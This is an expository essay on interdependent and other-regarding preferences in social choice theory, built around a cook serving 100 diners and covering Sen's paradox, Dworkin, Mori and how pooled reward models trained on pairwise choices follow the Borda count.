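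At the boundary, where both weights are 1, Nina's utility has to be $m_1$ more than Omar's, and his has to be $m_2$ more than hers. This is possible only if their own concerns cancel out, so that $m_1 + m_2 = 0$. If both concerns are zero, any pair of equal utilities will do, which is the same problem the two conformists had.

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) calls the condition that rules out these cases "non-reinforcing mutual affection". Roughly, it requires that if people start with consistent utilities and then form mistaken beliefs about how well everyone is doing, at least one person's resulting utility doesn't confirm the mistake. For two people, the condition is *ab* < 1. Two people who love each other, or two who hate each other, satisfy it only if their feelings aren't too strong. If one loves and the other hates, they always satisfy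 it because *ab* is negative.

A conformist and a contrarian can have definite utilities if their preferences come in degrees. Suppose Nina puts a weight of 0.5 on Omar's utility and he puts −0.5 on hers. A dish that is in itself worth 1 to her and 0 to him then gives her a utility of 0.8 and him −0.4. But a solution can exist without being stable. With weights of 2 and −1, the solution for the same dish is 1/3 for Nina and −1/3 for Omar. If they start anywhere else and keep adjusting to each other, their utilities swing by larger and larger amounts. Stability requires the product of the weights, *ab*, to be between −1 and 1.

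Although a weight such as 0.5 depends on how we compare the strength of Nina's and Omar's feelings, these conditions don't. If we double all the numbers on Omar's scale, we have to halve Nina's weight on him to describe the same preference. His weight on her then doubles, so the product *ab* stays the same. We can therefore find out whether their preferences are well defined without settling the exchange rate that caused trouble for the cook.

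### Larger groups

For any number of people, put the weights into a table *J*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*'s utility. In matrix notation, the equations and their solution are

$$U = m + JU, \qquad U = (I - J)^{-1}m$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. If the step-by-step calculation converges, it gives the same answer as the sum $m + Jm + J^2m + \dots$, in which each term is the effect of one more round of people responding to one another. It converges for every *m* exactly when all the eigenvalues of *J* are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For two people, this is the requirement that *ab* lies between −1 and 1.

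Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when a set of interdependent utility functions implies a single utility function for each person over allocations (who gets what). His condition, from the theory of *dominant-diagonal* matrices, is that we can choose a unit for each person's utility so that the weights each person gives to everyone else, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 1. A weight can exceed 1 in the original units. If Nina's weight on Omar is 3 and his on her is 0.2, multiplying all of his utilities by 4 changes these to 0.75 and 0.8. Heifetz and colleagues remark that for two people the condition requires both original weights to be below 1, but their own definition, which includes the choice of units, requires only that the product of the two weights, *ab*, is between −1 and 1.

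Bergstrom also extends the theory to an endless sequence of people to analyse benevolence between generations. Suppose each generation gives the next one's utility a weight of 0.5. Then it gives its grandchildren's own concerns a weight of 0.25 and its great-grandchildren's 0.125. Because the weights keep halving, the total is finite if those concerns stay within fixed limits.

In a large group, even small weights can be too large. Suppose each of the 100 diners gives every other diner's utility a weight of *c*, on the common scale assumed in the original table. Adding the 100 equations shows that total utility equals the total of people's own concerns divided by 1 − 99*c*. This formula is undefined when *c* reaches 1/99, or about 0.0101, because the denominator is then zero.

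| Weight on each other diner | Total for fresh and hot | Total for fresh and mild | Dish preferred by the 60 who like heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 300 | Hot |
| 0.005 | 535 | 594 | Hot |
| 0.009 | 2,477 | 2,752 | Mild |
| 0.02 | −276 | −306 | Hot |

As the weight rises towards the limit, the diners care more about the group's total relative to their own dinner. Once the weight passes about 0.0084, the 60 who like heat also prefer the mild dish, so all 100 diners agree. In the last row, the breakdown reverses the order of the totals, so a cook who used the formula without checking the condition would conclude that such considerate people should have the dish with the lower total of own concerns.

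### Responses that aren't proportional

In the linear model, an extra point for Omar always has the same effect on Nina. If the effect varies, preferences can fail to be well defined even if a change in one person's utility always changes the other's by a smaller amount. Heifetz and colleagues construct an example with two altruists. When each person's own concern is at its best possible level, the equations require each one's utility to be slightly higher than the other's. The required gap shrinks as their utilities rise but never reaches zero, so the utilities keep pushing each other up and no finite pair satisfies both equations.

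A small shortfall is enough to stop this. In the same example, if both people's own concerns are 0.01 below the best level, both have a utility of about 4.6. The example works because the response approaches one for one at high utilities. If the response always stayed below some fixed fraction, such as 0.99, there would be exactly one solution.

### Types defined by other types

So far, each person has responded to another person's utility. People often respond instead to what someone is like. Suppose Nina is generous only to generous people. If we define a generous person as one who is generous to generous people, the definition is circular.

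Economists use *type* to mean a full description of a person, including whatever affects their choices. Defining preferences in terms of other people's types is circular if those types consist of such preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, address this with "behavioural types", which describe a person's observable characteristics and personality. They define a standard, or "canonical", space of these types and give a condition that identifies which other collections of types are equivalent to parts of it.

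Some collections might fail to be well defined. For example, suppose there are two types of people, X and Y, and each is generous to its own type and mean to the other. If we swap the labels, the description stays the same. It doesn't specify what makes someone an X, so we couldn't use it to classify anybody. If we add that all X people wear red hats, we can describe them without mentioning types, as people in red hats who are generous to others in red hats.

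Gul and Pesendorfer use their framework to build a model of reciprocity that distinguishes strategic generosity from true generosity. If Omar buys Nina dinner, she may want to repay him if he did it because he likes her, but not if he did it to get a favour. The dinner is the same in either case, so a model in which preferences depend only on who gets what can't represent the difference.

Another way to avoid the circle is to build preferences up in levels. *Game Networks* (La Mura, 2013) begins with basic events that don't mention anyone's preferences, such as the cook serving hot food. The next level adds statements about how people rank those events, for example that Omar prefers hot food to mild. People can then have preferences about these statements too, so Nina can prefer that Omar likes hot food, and one level up, Omar can wish that she didn't care. Each level refers only to levels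 below it. Once all the finite levels are combined, another level would add nothing, because a preference about any statement in the collection is already in it.

Under some regularity conditions, La Mura can represent each person's preferences at every finite level with probabilities and utilities. This gives a precise meaning to statements like "I would like you to believe it", since beliefs also affect how people rank events. The construction provides a language for describing preferences, but doesn't guarantee that people's rules are consistent with each other. For example, we can use it to state that Nina wants what Omar wants and that Omar wants the opposite of what Nina wants. If indifference is ruled out, the two statements can't both be true. The language also covers only statements of finite depth, so it can't express "I share all of Omar's preferences, including those about mine"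 as a single statement.

Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi, in *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability*, construct a similar hierarchy. The first level is a person's unconditional preferences over lotteries, meaning what she would choose without learning anything about the others. The second level is what she would choose depending on the others' first-level preferences, and so on. Two people with different hierarchies will behave differently in some suitably designed game, so an observer could in principle detect the difference between their hierarchies.

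The observer can't learn this way why one person's preferences depend on another's. Nina might order whatever Omar orders because she wants them to have the same tastes, or because he knows which dishes this kitchen does well. Only the first reason makes her preference relative in content, but both could produce the same choices.

Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016) explain in *Bayesian Games with Intentions* that Bayesian games, the standard models of games in which players lack some information, can represent only some preferences about what other people expect. In their example of a preference that can be represented, a student is asked a yes-or-no question and doesn't know the answer. A right answer is worth 5 to him, passing is worth −2, and a wrong answer is worth −5, or −15 if his classmate knows the right one. A random guess is therefore worth 0 on average if she doesn't know the answer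 and −5 if she does, so he should guess in the first case and pass in the second. The model can represent his preference because her knowledge is about a fact that was settled before anyone acted.

An ordinary Bayesian game can't represent a player who wants to surprise his opponent, because a player's type includes beliefs about the state of the world but not about what the players will do. Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by giving each player two strategies. The *intended* strategy is part of the player's type, so other players can have beliefs about it, and the *actual* strategy is what the player does. In equilibrium the two have to be the same.

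This lets them represent surprise, guilt and similar motives without writing out long chains of beliefs about beliefs. But they show that an equilibrium doesn't always exist. For example, a cook may want above all to serve something the diners don't expect. If the diners know what he intends to serve, he will want to serve something else. He is in the same position as the contrarian, and defining his type more carefully doesn't help.

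### What people have to report

When people's preferences depend on one another, they need to communicate their own concerns and how they respond to other people's preferences. If they report only the resulting preference, the report goes out of date as soon as someone else's preferences change. Suppose Nina tells the cook that she wants mild food, when she actually wants whatever Omar wants. If Omar starts to like hot food, the cook's record of Nina's preference will be wrong, even though she still wants whatever Omar wants.

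A change in the group can have the same effect. If the 100 diners each give the others' utilities a weight of 0.009, all of them will ask for mild food. Suppose the cook later makes dinner for only the 60 who like heat. Going by what they told her, she will serve mild food, though all of them now want it hot. She needed to know that they liked heat and that they were giving it up for the other 40.

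With more than two people, someone's preference can even change because of a person they have never heard of. Heifetz and colleagues describe a case like the following. Omar cares about Nina, while Nina and her friend Lena care about each other, and all of the weights are 0.5. Solving the equations gives

$$U_{\text{Omar}} = m_{\text{Omar}} + 0.67\,m_{\text{Nina}} + 0.33\,m_{\text{Lena}}$$

Omar has a stake in Lena's dinner because it affects how Nina feels. If Nina stops caring about Lena, his weight on Nina's own concern falls to 0.5 and his weight on Lena's falls to zero. He couldn't have given the cook the original weights without knowing about Lena, but he could easily have told the cook what he likes to eat and how much he cares about Nina. If everyone reports what they like to eat and how much they care about each of the others, the cook can work out the weights.

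The cook also needs to know whether people are reporting their own concerns or their final utilities. Nina and Omar, for example, had weights of 0.5 and own concerns of 1 and 0. If they report their final utilities of 1.33 and 0.67, and the cook mistakes these for their own concerns, she will apply the weights a second time and get 2.22 and 1.78. She will then think Nina's utility is only 25% higher than Omar's, when it is twice as high.

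People may find it hard to separate what they want for themselves from what they want because of others. Someone who has eaten with the same family for twenty years might not know whether she likes mild food or has just got used to wanting what her children want. Asking what she would order if she were eating alone would help, but watching how she votes on a shared meal wouldn't, because the same dish affects both her and her children. If each of them could have a different dish, the cook could offer to change only the children's food and see how much of her own food she would give up in exchange.

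A full report could also be very long, because each of the 100 diners would have to state up to 99 weights, one for every other diner. But most people probably care about strangers to a similar, small extent. A listener who knows this needs to hear only about the exceptions, such as a diner's husband or an old enemy.

### When everyone wants the common good

Suppose the cook asks what the diners want and all 100 tell her that they want whatever is best for everyone. She asks what that is, and they say it is whatever people want on the whole. If they really have no other preference, their utilities satisfy

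$$U_i = \bar{U} \quad \text{for every diner } i$$

where $\bar{U}$ is the average of all the diners' utilities. This is true whenever the diners all have the same utility for a dish, whatever it is. They could all love hot food or all hate it, and nothing in their answers even counts against stale food. "The common good" then refers only to itself, and has lost its connection with anything that anybody wanted.

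The diners presumably had tastes but stopped mentioning them because it seemed selfish to bring them up. Something similar happens when a family chooses a restaurant and everyone politely says they don't mind, or when raters for an AI company choose the answers they expect other raters to prefer.

This is a problem only if people define the common good by what everyone wants. If someone instead means that the food should be nourishing and nobody should go hungry, their preference is well defined, and the cook can treat it as one of that person's own concerns.

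There is also a more general reply. People rarely lose all of their own concerns, and even a little independence restores a definite answer. Suppose each diner gives the group's average a weight of $w_i$ and their own concern the rest:

$$U_i = (1 - w_i)\,m_i + w_i\,\bar{U}$$

Averaging these equations over all the diners and solving for $\bar{U}$ gives

$$\bar{U} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - w_i)\,m_i}{\sum_i (1 - w_i)}$$

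If everyone has the same *w*, this is the ordinary average of their own concerns, even when *w* is 0.99. At that value, if the diners start with a mistaken idea of the average and keep correcting it, each round removes only 1% of the error, so halving the error takes 69 rounds.

The answer is definite as long as at least one diner has a *w* below 1, since everyone in this model responds to the whole group. One such person wouldn't be enough if some people responded to only part of the group. If 40 of the diners cared only about what was best for those 40, and none of them had concerns of their own, the tastes of the other 60 could not determine what the 40 wanted. For the answer to be definite, everyone has to be connected, through the people they care about, to someone with an independent concern.

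Even when the formula gives a definite answer, the answer can be strange, because the formula counts each person's taste in proportion to the weight they give it. If 99 diners want only the common good and one gives even slight weight to his own taste in food, the common good is identical to his taste. Or suppose the 60 diners who like heat have a *w* of 0.5 and the 40 who dislike it have a *w* of 0.9. If everyone had the same *w*, mild food would win by 0.3 points. But because the diners who dislike heat are more considerate, hot food has the higher average by 0.97 points, and the cook would serve it.

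## Whether preferences about other people should be counted

The 40 diners who dislike heat ended up with hot food because they were more considerate than the other 60. The cook could have avoided this by counting only what each diner wanted to eat, but then she would have ignored something the 40 sincerely wanted.

Her problem also arises for preferences that don't depend on what other people prefer. A man may want his neighbour to eat more chilli, for example, whether or not she wants to. Economists and philosophers usually discuss both kinds together, as preferences about other people.

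Even weak preferences of this kind can decide the result. Suppose the cook can now give each diner a separate dish, so the 60 get hot food and the 40 get mild. Each of the 60 also slightly prefers that everybody else eat hot food, and gains 0.06 points for each of the 40 who does. If one of the 40 is switched to hot food, that person loses 3 points but the 60 gain a total of 3.6. A cook who adds up utilities will therefore serve hot food to all 100, although nobody's own dinner improves and 40 people's dinners get worse.

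### One book and two readers

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that a conflict arises even if nobody adds up utilities. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd. The possible outcomes are that Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
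| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but not as much as he would enjoy making Prude read it. Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading, and the group follows the weak Pareto principle, so it prefers whatever everybody prefers.

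1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own affair. He prefers that nobody does, so the group ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's own affair. He prefers to read it, so the group ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so the group ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

The group's ranking is circular, as Econlib shows in a retelling of the example. Whichever option the group chooses, it ranks another one higher.

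Sen proved more generally that no rule can avoid such circles for every combination of preferences if it obeys the weak Pareto principle and gives each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options. We can escape Arrow's theorem by dropping the independence of irrelevant alternatives or by comparing how strongly people want things, but neither helps here. The three steps conflict however much we know about the two men's feelings.

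The conflict disappears if neither man cares what the other reads. Both would then prefer that Lewd, rather than Prude, read the book, which is consistent with steps 1 and 2, and Lewd would read it.

### Ways out of the paradox

One solution is to give up step 3 when people agree only because each is interfering in the other's affairs. Mori (2026) says in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* that many writers find the weak Pareto principle less compelling when people care about what happens to others. The drawback is that Lewd reads the book although both men would rather Prude did. A related proposal applies the Pareto principle only to the choice of a code of rights. People could all agree to a code even though it occasionally gives a result nobody likes.

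Another response is to let the two men trade their rights. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), they agree that Prude will read the book, and the passage calls this their joint first preference. In Sen's version it is only Lewd's first preference, since Prude would most like nobody to read the book. Both men still prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so they have a reason to make the deal. But once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather not read it. Somebody would have to watch him read to enforce the deal, which would invade the privacy that the rights are meant to protect.

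We could also say that people lose their rights if they try to interfere with other people's. Both men would then lose theirs, leaving only step 3, which rules out Lewd's reading the book but doesn't settle whether Prude or nobody should read it. Prude would also lose his right to refuse a book he hates, merely for disapproving of Lewd's reading it. Or we could stop requiring a rule to handle every combination of preferences. Mori lists several works that avoid the paradox by restricting which preferences people may have. Such a rule may work well for people whose preferences concern only their own affairs, but it doesn't cover Prude and Lewd.

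Most of these proposals require us to know which matters are someone's own affair. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith uses "meddling preferences" to mean preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. He imagines a law-abiding group who spend their spare money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Others may think this is a waste, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. But parents aren't allowed to torture their children, even in their own living room with the blinds drawn. Where the boundary lies depends on ideas about harm and consent, and people's preferences about one another don't settle it.

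Someone who doesn't think of freedom as the right to decide certain matters may face the same difficulty. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) argues that the philosopher Philip Pettit's "republican" account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's condition and vulnerable to a version of the same paradox.

### Dworkin's argument about double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that utilitarians should leave out preferences about other people. In a 1976 essay on university admissions for The New York Review of Books, he distinguished *personal* preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external* preferences, about how goods and opportunities go to others. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences,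 each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from an admirer's. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

Nina and Omar can show the arithmetic. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be their own concerns, and suppose that Nina gives Omar's a weight of 0.5 while he cares only about himself:

$$U_1 = m_1 + 0.5\,m_2, \qquad U_2 = m_2, \qquad U_1 + U_2 = m_1 + 1.5\,m_2$$

Suppose a cook has one portion left, which is worth 1.2 to Nina and 1 to Omar. If the cook counts only what each of them wants for themselves, Nina gets it. But Nina also gains 0.5 if Omar eats it. When the cook counts that too, the total is 1.5 if Omar gets the portion and 1.2 if Nina does, so Omar gets it. Nina loses the portion because she cares about Omar, even though she would have preferred to eat it herself.

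If Omar also gave Nina's concerns a weight of 0.5, both people's concerns would count 1.5 times and Nina would get the food. The distortion therefore comes from uneven regard for others. Dworkin expected such unevenness to be common, because despised people may be unable or unwilling to develop opposing preferences that would restore the balance.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody is counted twice. In the sum above, the cook counts Nina's utility once and Omar's once, and if she discarded part of Nina's utility, she would be treating Nina as less than a full person. Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), replied that this objection would work for votes, because someone who gives her vote to a friend has none left for herself. Reporting an extra preference, however, doesn't reduce the weight of a person's other preferences.

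That reply depends on how the cook puts people on a common scale. Suppose $m_1$ and $m_2$ can each be anything from 0 to 1. Nina's utility then has a range of 1.5, so under the equal-range rule the cook divides it by 1.5:

$$\frac{m_1 + 0.5\,m_2}{1.5} + m_2 \approx 0.67\,m_1 + 1.33\,m_2$$

Under this rule, preferences do work like votes, and Nina has given a third of her vote to Omar. If the cook deleted that third without rescaling the rest, Nina would have only two-thirds of a vote, as Hart feared. But Omar's concerns now count twice as much as Nina's instead of 1.5 times as much, so Dworkin's complaint about the result is stronger than before.

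Dworkin said the phrase "double counting" was meant to summarise his argument, and he didn't insist on it. He argues that utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, and that some external preferences are opposed to that. He imagines a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. Officials who try to satisfy everyone's preferences equally will then give Sarah more than her share. Similarly, a Nazi may want Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian might reply that he counts the Nazi's disappointment as a fact without accepting the Nazi's theory. Dworkin thinks this is inconsistent, because utilitarianism implies that the Nazi's theory is false and that officials should oppose it, so they can't also have a duty to satisfy his preference for it.

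This argument works best against people who want some preferences to count for more than others. Dworkin extends it to people who simply feel special affection for Sarah, but it is less convincing there. A mother who hopes that her son enjoys his dinner needn't have any view about how much weight officials should give his preferences.

Dworkin also recognised that it may be impossible to separate the two kinds of preference. For example, a white student's wish for white classmates is about the company he keeps, but he may have it only because he holds black people in contempt. His solution was to give people rights that override the total, including a right not to lose goods or opportunities because others care less about them. Officials then don't have to separate the two kinds in every case, though they still have to judge whether a policy would have been justified without the prejudice.

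### Excluding malice

Harsanyi, whose theorem requires the group to add up weighted utilities, proposed a narrower exclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), leaving out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality is based on goodwill towards others, which doesn't oblige us to help one person hurt another.

Counting preferences about other people can favor treating an unpopular person badly. Suppose 60 diners each give one woman's concerns a weight of −0.02. If she gives them a weight of 1, their total weight is 1 − 60 × 0.02 = −0.2, so the cook can raise total preference satisfaction by serving her food she hates. Carlsmith also thinks that sadists are a particular problem for pure preference utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. He adds that people who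 reject this view can still give other people's preferences weight in their own right.

The political theorist Robert Goodin gave a more general defence of filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out of it, such as constitutional rights. A right to fresh food would stop the cook from serving the unpopular woman something stale, but the others' dislike of her could still count against whichever fresh dish she preferred. A filter on inputs would remove that dislike from the count.

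Goodin also argued that filtering people's preferences can be compatible with respecting them. People have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes. They may also put aside some private wishes when they take part in a public decision. A spiteful man might therefore, on reflection, want his spite left out. But this argument doesn't apply to people who are content to be spiteful, whose preferences most need filtering.

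In the arithmetic, kindness and malice differ only in sign. The diners' preferences alone give the cook no reason to keep a weight of +0.5 and drop a weight of −0.5, so she needs a separate moral premise. Harsanyi appealed to goodwill, but that doesn't settle every case. Someone who wants her boss to lose his bonus could be envious or think the bonus unjust, and she may not be sure which.

The same uncertainty affects Sen's paradox. If Lewd is malicious, Harsanyi's rule removes his wish for Prude to read the book. Lewd would then rather read it himself, so the two men no longer agree on step 3, which breaks the circle. If Lewd believes the book would do Prude good, his wish is benevolent and the paradox remains.

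### Excluding kindness as well

Dworkin's rule avoids having to tell kindness from malice by excluding both, but it can produce results that nobody wants. Suppose the cook can improve either a mother's meal by 1 point or her son's by 0.8. The mother gives her son's concerns a weight of 2, so improving his meal is worth 1.6 to her. She would rather the cook improved his meal, and so would he. A cook who counts only each person's concern for their own meal will improve the mother's, against the wishes of both. Overruling this agreement is harder to defend than overruling the one between Prude and Lewd, because neither mother nor son is interfering with the other.

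Much of politics is also about other people. In a letter responding to Dworkin's essay, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that arguments for welfare programmes, or for any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. But Dworkin's essay also allows the argument that a policy can be right because it makes a society more just, even if the citizens prefer inequality. In his later reply to Hart, Dworkin accepted that people should campaign and vote for what they think is just. The liberals who campaigned to legalise homosexual relationships in England in the 1960s expressed their political preferences, but they didn't argue that the popularity of those preferences made the reform just.

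Dworkin would treat moral views as claims that may be true or false, not as amounts of satisfaction to add up. This is a good answer for a legislator who can consider the arguments, but it is less useful to someone who has only a record of what people prefer, because that person would have to delete the moral views in it and put nothing in their place. The legal scholar John Ely pointed out that Dworkin's scheme would exclude even the preference of a voter who supports a policy on utilitarian grounds, after considering everybody's preferences, because that preference is also external.

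Some of the deleted views would be about how to combine preferences. The post *“Moral” as a preference label* treats the wish to give moral preferences more weight than selfish ones as itself a preference. A comment on the post suggests that moral preferences are largely about how different people's values should be combined. Support for free speech, for example, is a view about what to do when one person wants to say something that another doesn't want said. If the cook asked the diners whether to count kindness, Dworkin's rule would require her to ignore every answer that concerned the other diners.

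### Letting people decide their own outcomes

Mori asks what follows if society respects each person's wishes about what happens to that person alone. He describes a social outcome as a list of individual outcomes, such as what each diner eats. In his model, the preferences of individuals and society over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility.

He first needs a way to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. Suppose a coin decides what Nina and Omar eat. In one arrangement, heads gives them both hot food and tails gives them both mild. In the other, heads gives Nina hot food and Omar mild, and tails does the reverse. Each of them has a 50% chance of hot food either way. Nina's preferences satisfy *mutual independence* if she is always indifferent between arrangements like these, which differ only in how her own outcome is correlated with other people's.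 Writing her own dish first, this means that

$$\tfrac12 u(\text{hot},\text{hot}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{mild},\text{mild}) = \tfrac12 u(\text{hot},\text{mild}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{mild},\text{hot})$$

Rearranging the equation shows that getting hot food instead of mild makes the same difference to her whatever Omar eats:

$$u(\text{hot},\text{hot}) - u(\text{mild},\text{hot}) = u(\text{hot},\text{mild}) - u(\text{mild},\text{mild})$$

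Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that a person's utility splits into two parts exactly when this condition holds:

$$u_i(x) = u_{i,i}(x_i) + u_{i,-i}(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is what happens to person *i* and $x_{-i}$ is what happens to everyone else. The condition allows people to care a great deal about others, and even about fairness among them. It fails for anyone whose enjoyment of her own food depends on what others are eating, such as a conformist who wants the same dish as her friend or someone who would feel guilty about eating better than the rest of the table. Mori notes that it may also fail for students choosing schools, since they may care who their classmates will be.

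Mori's axiom for society is *individual sovereignty*. If two gambles differ only in what one person gets, society must rank them as that person does. Without mutual independence, this axiom can be impossible to satisfy. If Nina is a conformist about food and Omar a contrarian, deferring to each of them about their own dinner produces the same cycle as before. Allan Gibbard found a conflict of this kind in 1974 that doesn't involve the Pareto principle.

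If everyone's preferences do satisfy mutual independence, Mori proves that society respects individual sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the parts that concern people's own outcomes:

$$u_0(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_{i,i}(x_i), \qquad w_i > 0$$

The reason is roughly that we can get from any outcome to any other by changing one person's outcome at a time. At each step, society's gain or loss has to be a fixed multiple of that person's own gain or loss. What people want for others therefore doesn't affect the result, except that it may influence those multiples. The cook with separate dishes would give the 40 their mild food, however much the 60 wanted them to eat hot food.

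Sovereignty applies only when a single person's outcome is at stake, but it ends up excluding preferences about others from every decision. It also requires society to give up the Pareto principle. In Sen's example, Mori's rule ranks Lewd reading the book first and Prude reading it last, although both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. Mori accepts that someone who wants to include preferences about others could treat the theorem as an argument against such a strong form of liberalism. He also describes a complementary result by Eden and Piacquadio (2026). In their model, what people want for others almost entirely determines society's welfare measure if that measure increases with each individual's overall utility.

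The weights still have to come from somewhere, and Mori suggests getting them from how people weigh one another. This requires everyone to care at least slightly about everyone else, and to want for each person what that person wants for himself. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*'s own concerns. For *n* people, society's weight on person *j* is the geometric mean

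$$w_j = \left(\prod_{i} \alpha_{ij}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose Nina gives herself, Omar and Lena weights of 1 each. Omar and Lena each give themselves and Nina 1, but give each other only ⅛. In society's ranking, Nina's weight is then 1, and Omar's and Lena's are each the cube root of ⅛, or 0.5. Changing the units of anyone's utility changes the weights to match, so the ranking stays the same. People's concern for others therefore provides an exchange rate between their utilities, which their preferences about food could not.

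Mori proves that when there are at least three people, this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. First, if everyone has the same preferences, society must adopt them. Second, society's ranking must not depend on which person holds which preferences. Third, when a decision affects only some people, society's ranking must depend only on how individuals feel about those people and their outcomes. The equal-range rule breaks the third axiom, because if someone cares more about a person the decision doesn't affect, her range widens and she has less influence on the decision.

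However, Nina counts for twice as much as Omar or Lena only because those two care so little about each other. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit people's prejudices about race, gender and class, and that someone with many friends might count for more than someone with none. Sarah's admirers would still get what they want through the weights.

Sovereignty also has less force when one person's outcome can't change without changing someone else's. If three people each get one of three houses, nobody can move unless somebody else does. A man who most wants the allocations that give him the first house may like that house best, or he may dislike it and want to keep the others out of it. We can't tell which from his preferences over the allocations, and individual sovereignty doesn't restrict how society ranks those allocations. Adding a vacant house restores the theorem, because people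 can then move one at a time.

The cook's original problem is like the one with three houses. She makes a single dish for all 100 diners, so none of her choices affects only one of them. Sovereignty would require her to serve mild food to the 40 if she could cook for them separately, but it allows either dish when everyone must eat the same one.

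## What a single reward model learns from many people

Developers train a reward model on many people's judgments by collecting pairwise choices from a large group of raters, dropping the raters' identities, and fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all the choices. Each answer therefore gets a single score for everyone.

### Pooling the diners' choices

Suppose the 100 diners compare dishes in pairs, and each diner's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities in the original table. A developer sees the choices but not who made them.

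| Choice | Each of the 60 who like heat | Each of the 40 who dislike it | All choices pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh over stale, same heat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Hot over mild, same freshness | 81.8% | 4.7% | 51.0% |
| Fresh and hot over stale and mild | 98.9% | 50.0% | 79.3% |
| Fresh and mild over stale and hot | 81.8% | 99.8% | 89.0% |

Assume for now that the two dishes in a pair always differ in only one feature, as in the top two rows. Fresh beats stale 95.3% of the time, and the weight on freshness that produces this rate is 3, which is every diner's true weight. For heat, the pooled rate is

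$$0.6\,\sigma(1.5) + 0.4\,\sigma(-3) = 0.6 \times 0.818 + 0.4 \times 0.047 = 0.510$$

and the fitted weight is ln(0.510/0.490), or +0.04. The mean of the diners' true weights is −0.3. A cook who followed the reward model would therefore serve hot food, although mild food has the higher total utility.

The error arises because the logistic curve flattens out. A diner with a weight of −1.5 would choose hot food 18% of the time, and doubling that dislike to −3 only lowers the rate to 5%. Even if the 40 people who hate heat never chose hot food, the pooled rate would be 49.1% and the fitted weight −0.04. Their choices can't push the weight any lower, however strong their dislike.

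So the fit keeps the preference that nobody in this town needs to mention and reduces the one that distinguishes the diners from one another almost to zero. All of these diners care whether their food is hot, but a weight of +0.04 would accurately describe 100 people who hardly care.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model, such as who the rater is. They prove that when pooled training data has hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which here means the average rate at which an option beats the others.

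The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, nudging an option's score up or down brings no improvement. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, this happens when the average win rate implied by the scores matches the one in the data:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) \quad \text{for every option } a$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the pooled rate at which people choose *a* over *b*. The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

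To apply this to the diners, suppose they compare all six pairs of dishes equally often. The fresh, mild dish wins 77.8% of its comparisons and the fresh, hot dish 75.2%, so the mild dish now has the higher score. The fitted weight for heat is −0.11 instead of +0.04, and the weight for freshness falls from 3 to 2.17. The diners' tastes are the same as before, but the developer has added the pairs in the bottom two rows of the table. These pairs give some information about how strong the diners' preferences are. The 40 choose the fresh, hot dish over the stale, mild one only half the time, because they dislike heat as much as staleness.

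Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count, for people who choose without error, as the average of an option's percentile position among each person's own preferences. This is in effect another normalisation, because a preference for one option over another counts by how many places apart the person ranks them, however strong the preference is. In their example, a company trains an assistant to advise students on university admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would slightly rather not read about a grant for students from poor families. The poorer students need the information badly, but the model learns to leave it out.

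Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled scores do rank options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That assumption would be reasonable if the deviations were slips of attention. It is false for the diners, because each diner deviates from the average only on the two hot dishes, and by the same amount on both.

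Like the equal-range rule, the Borda count rewards dishonesty. If ten of the 60 diners who like heat always claim to prefer the stale, hot dish to the fresh, mild one, the mild dish's average win rate falls enough that the fresh, hot dish ranks first.

### The effect of choosing the pairs

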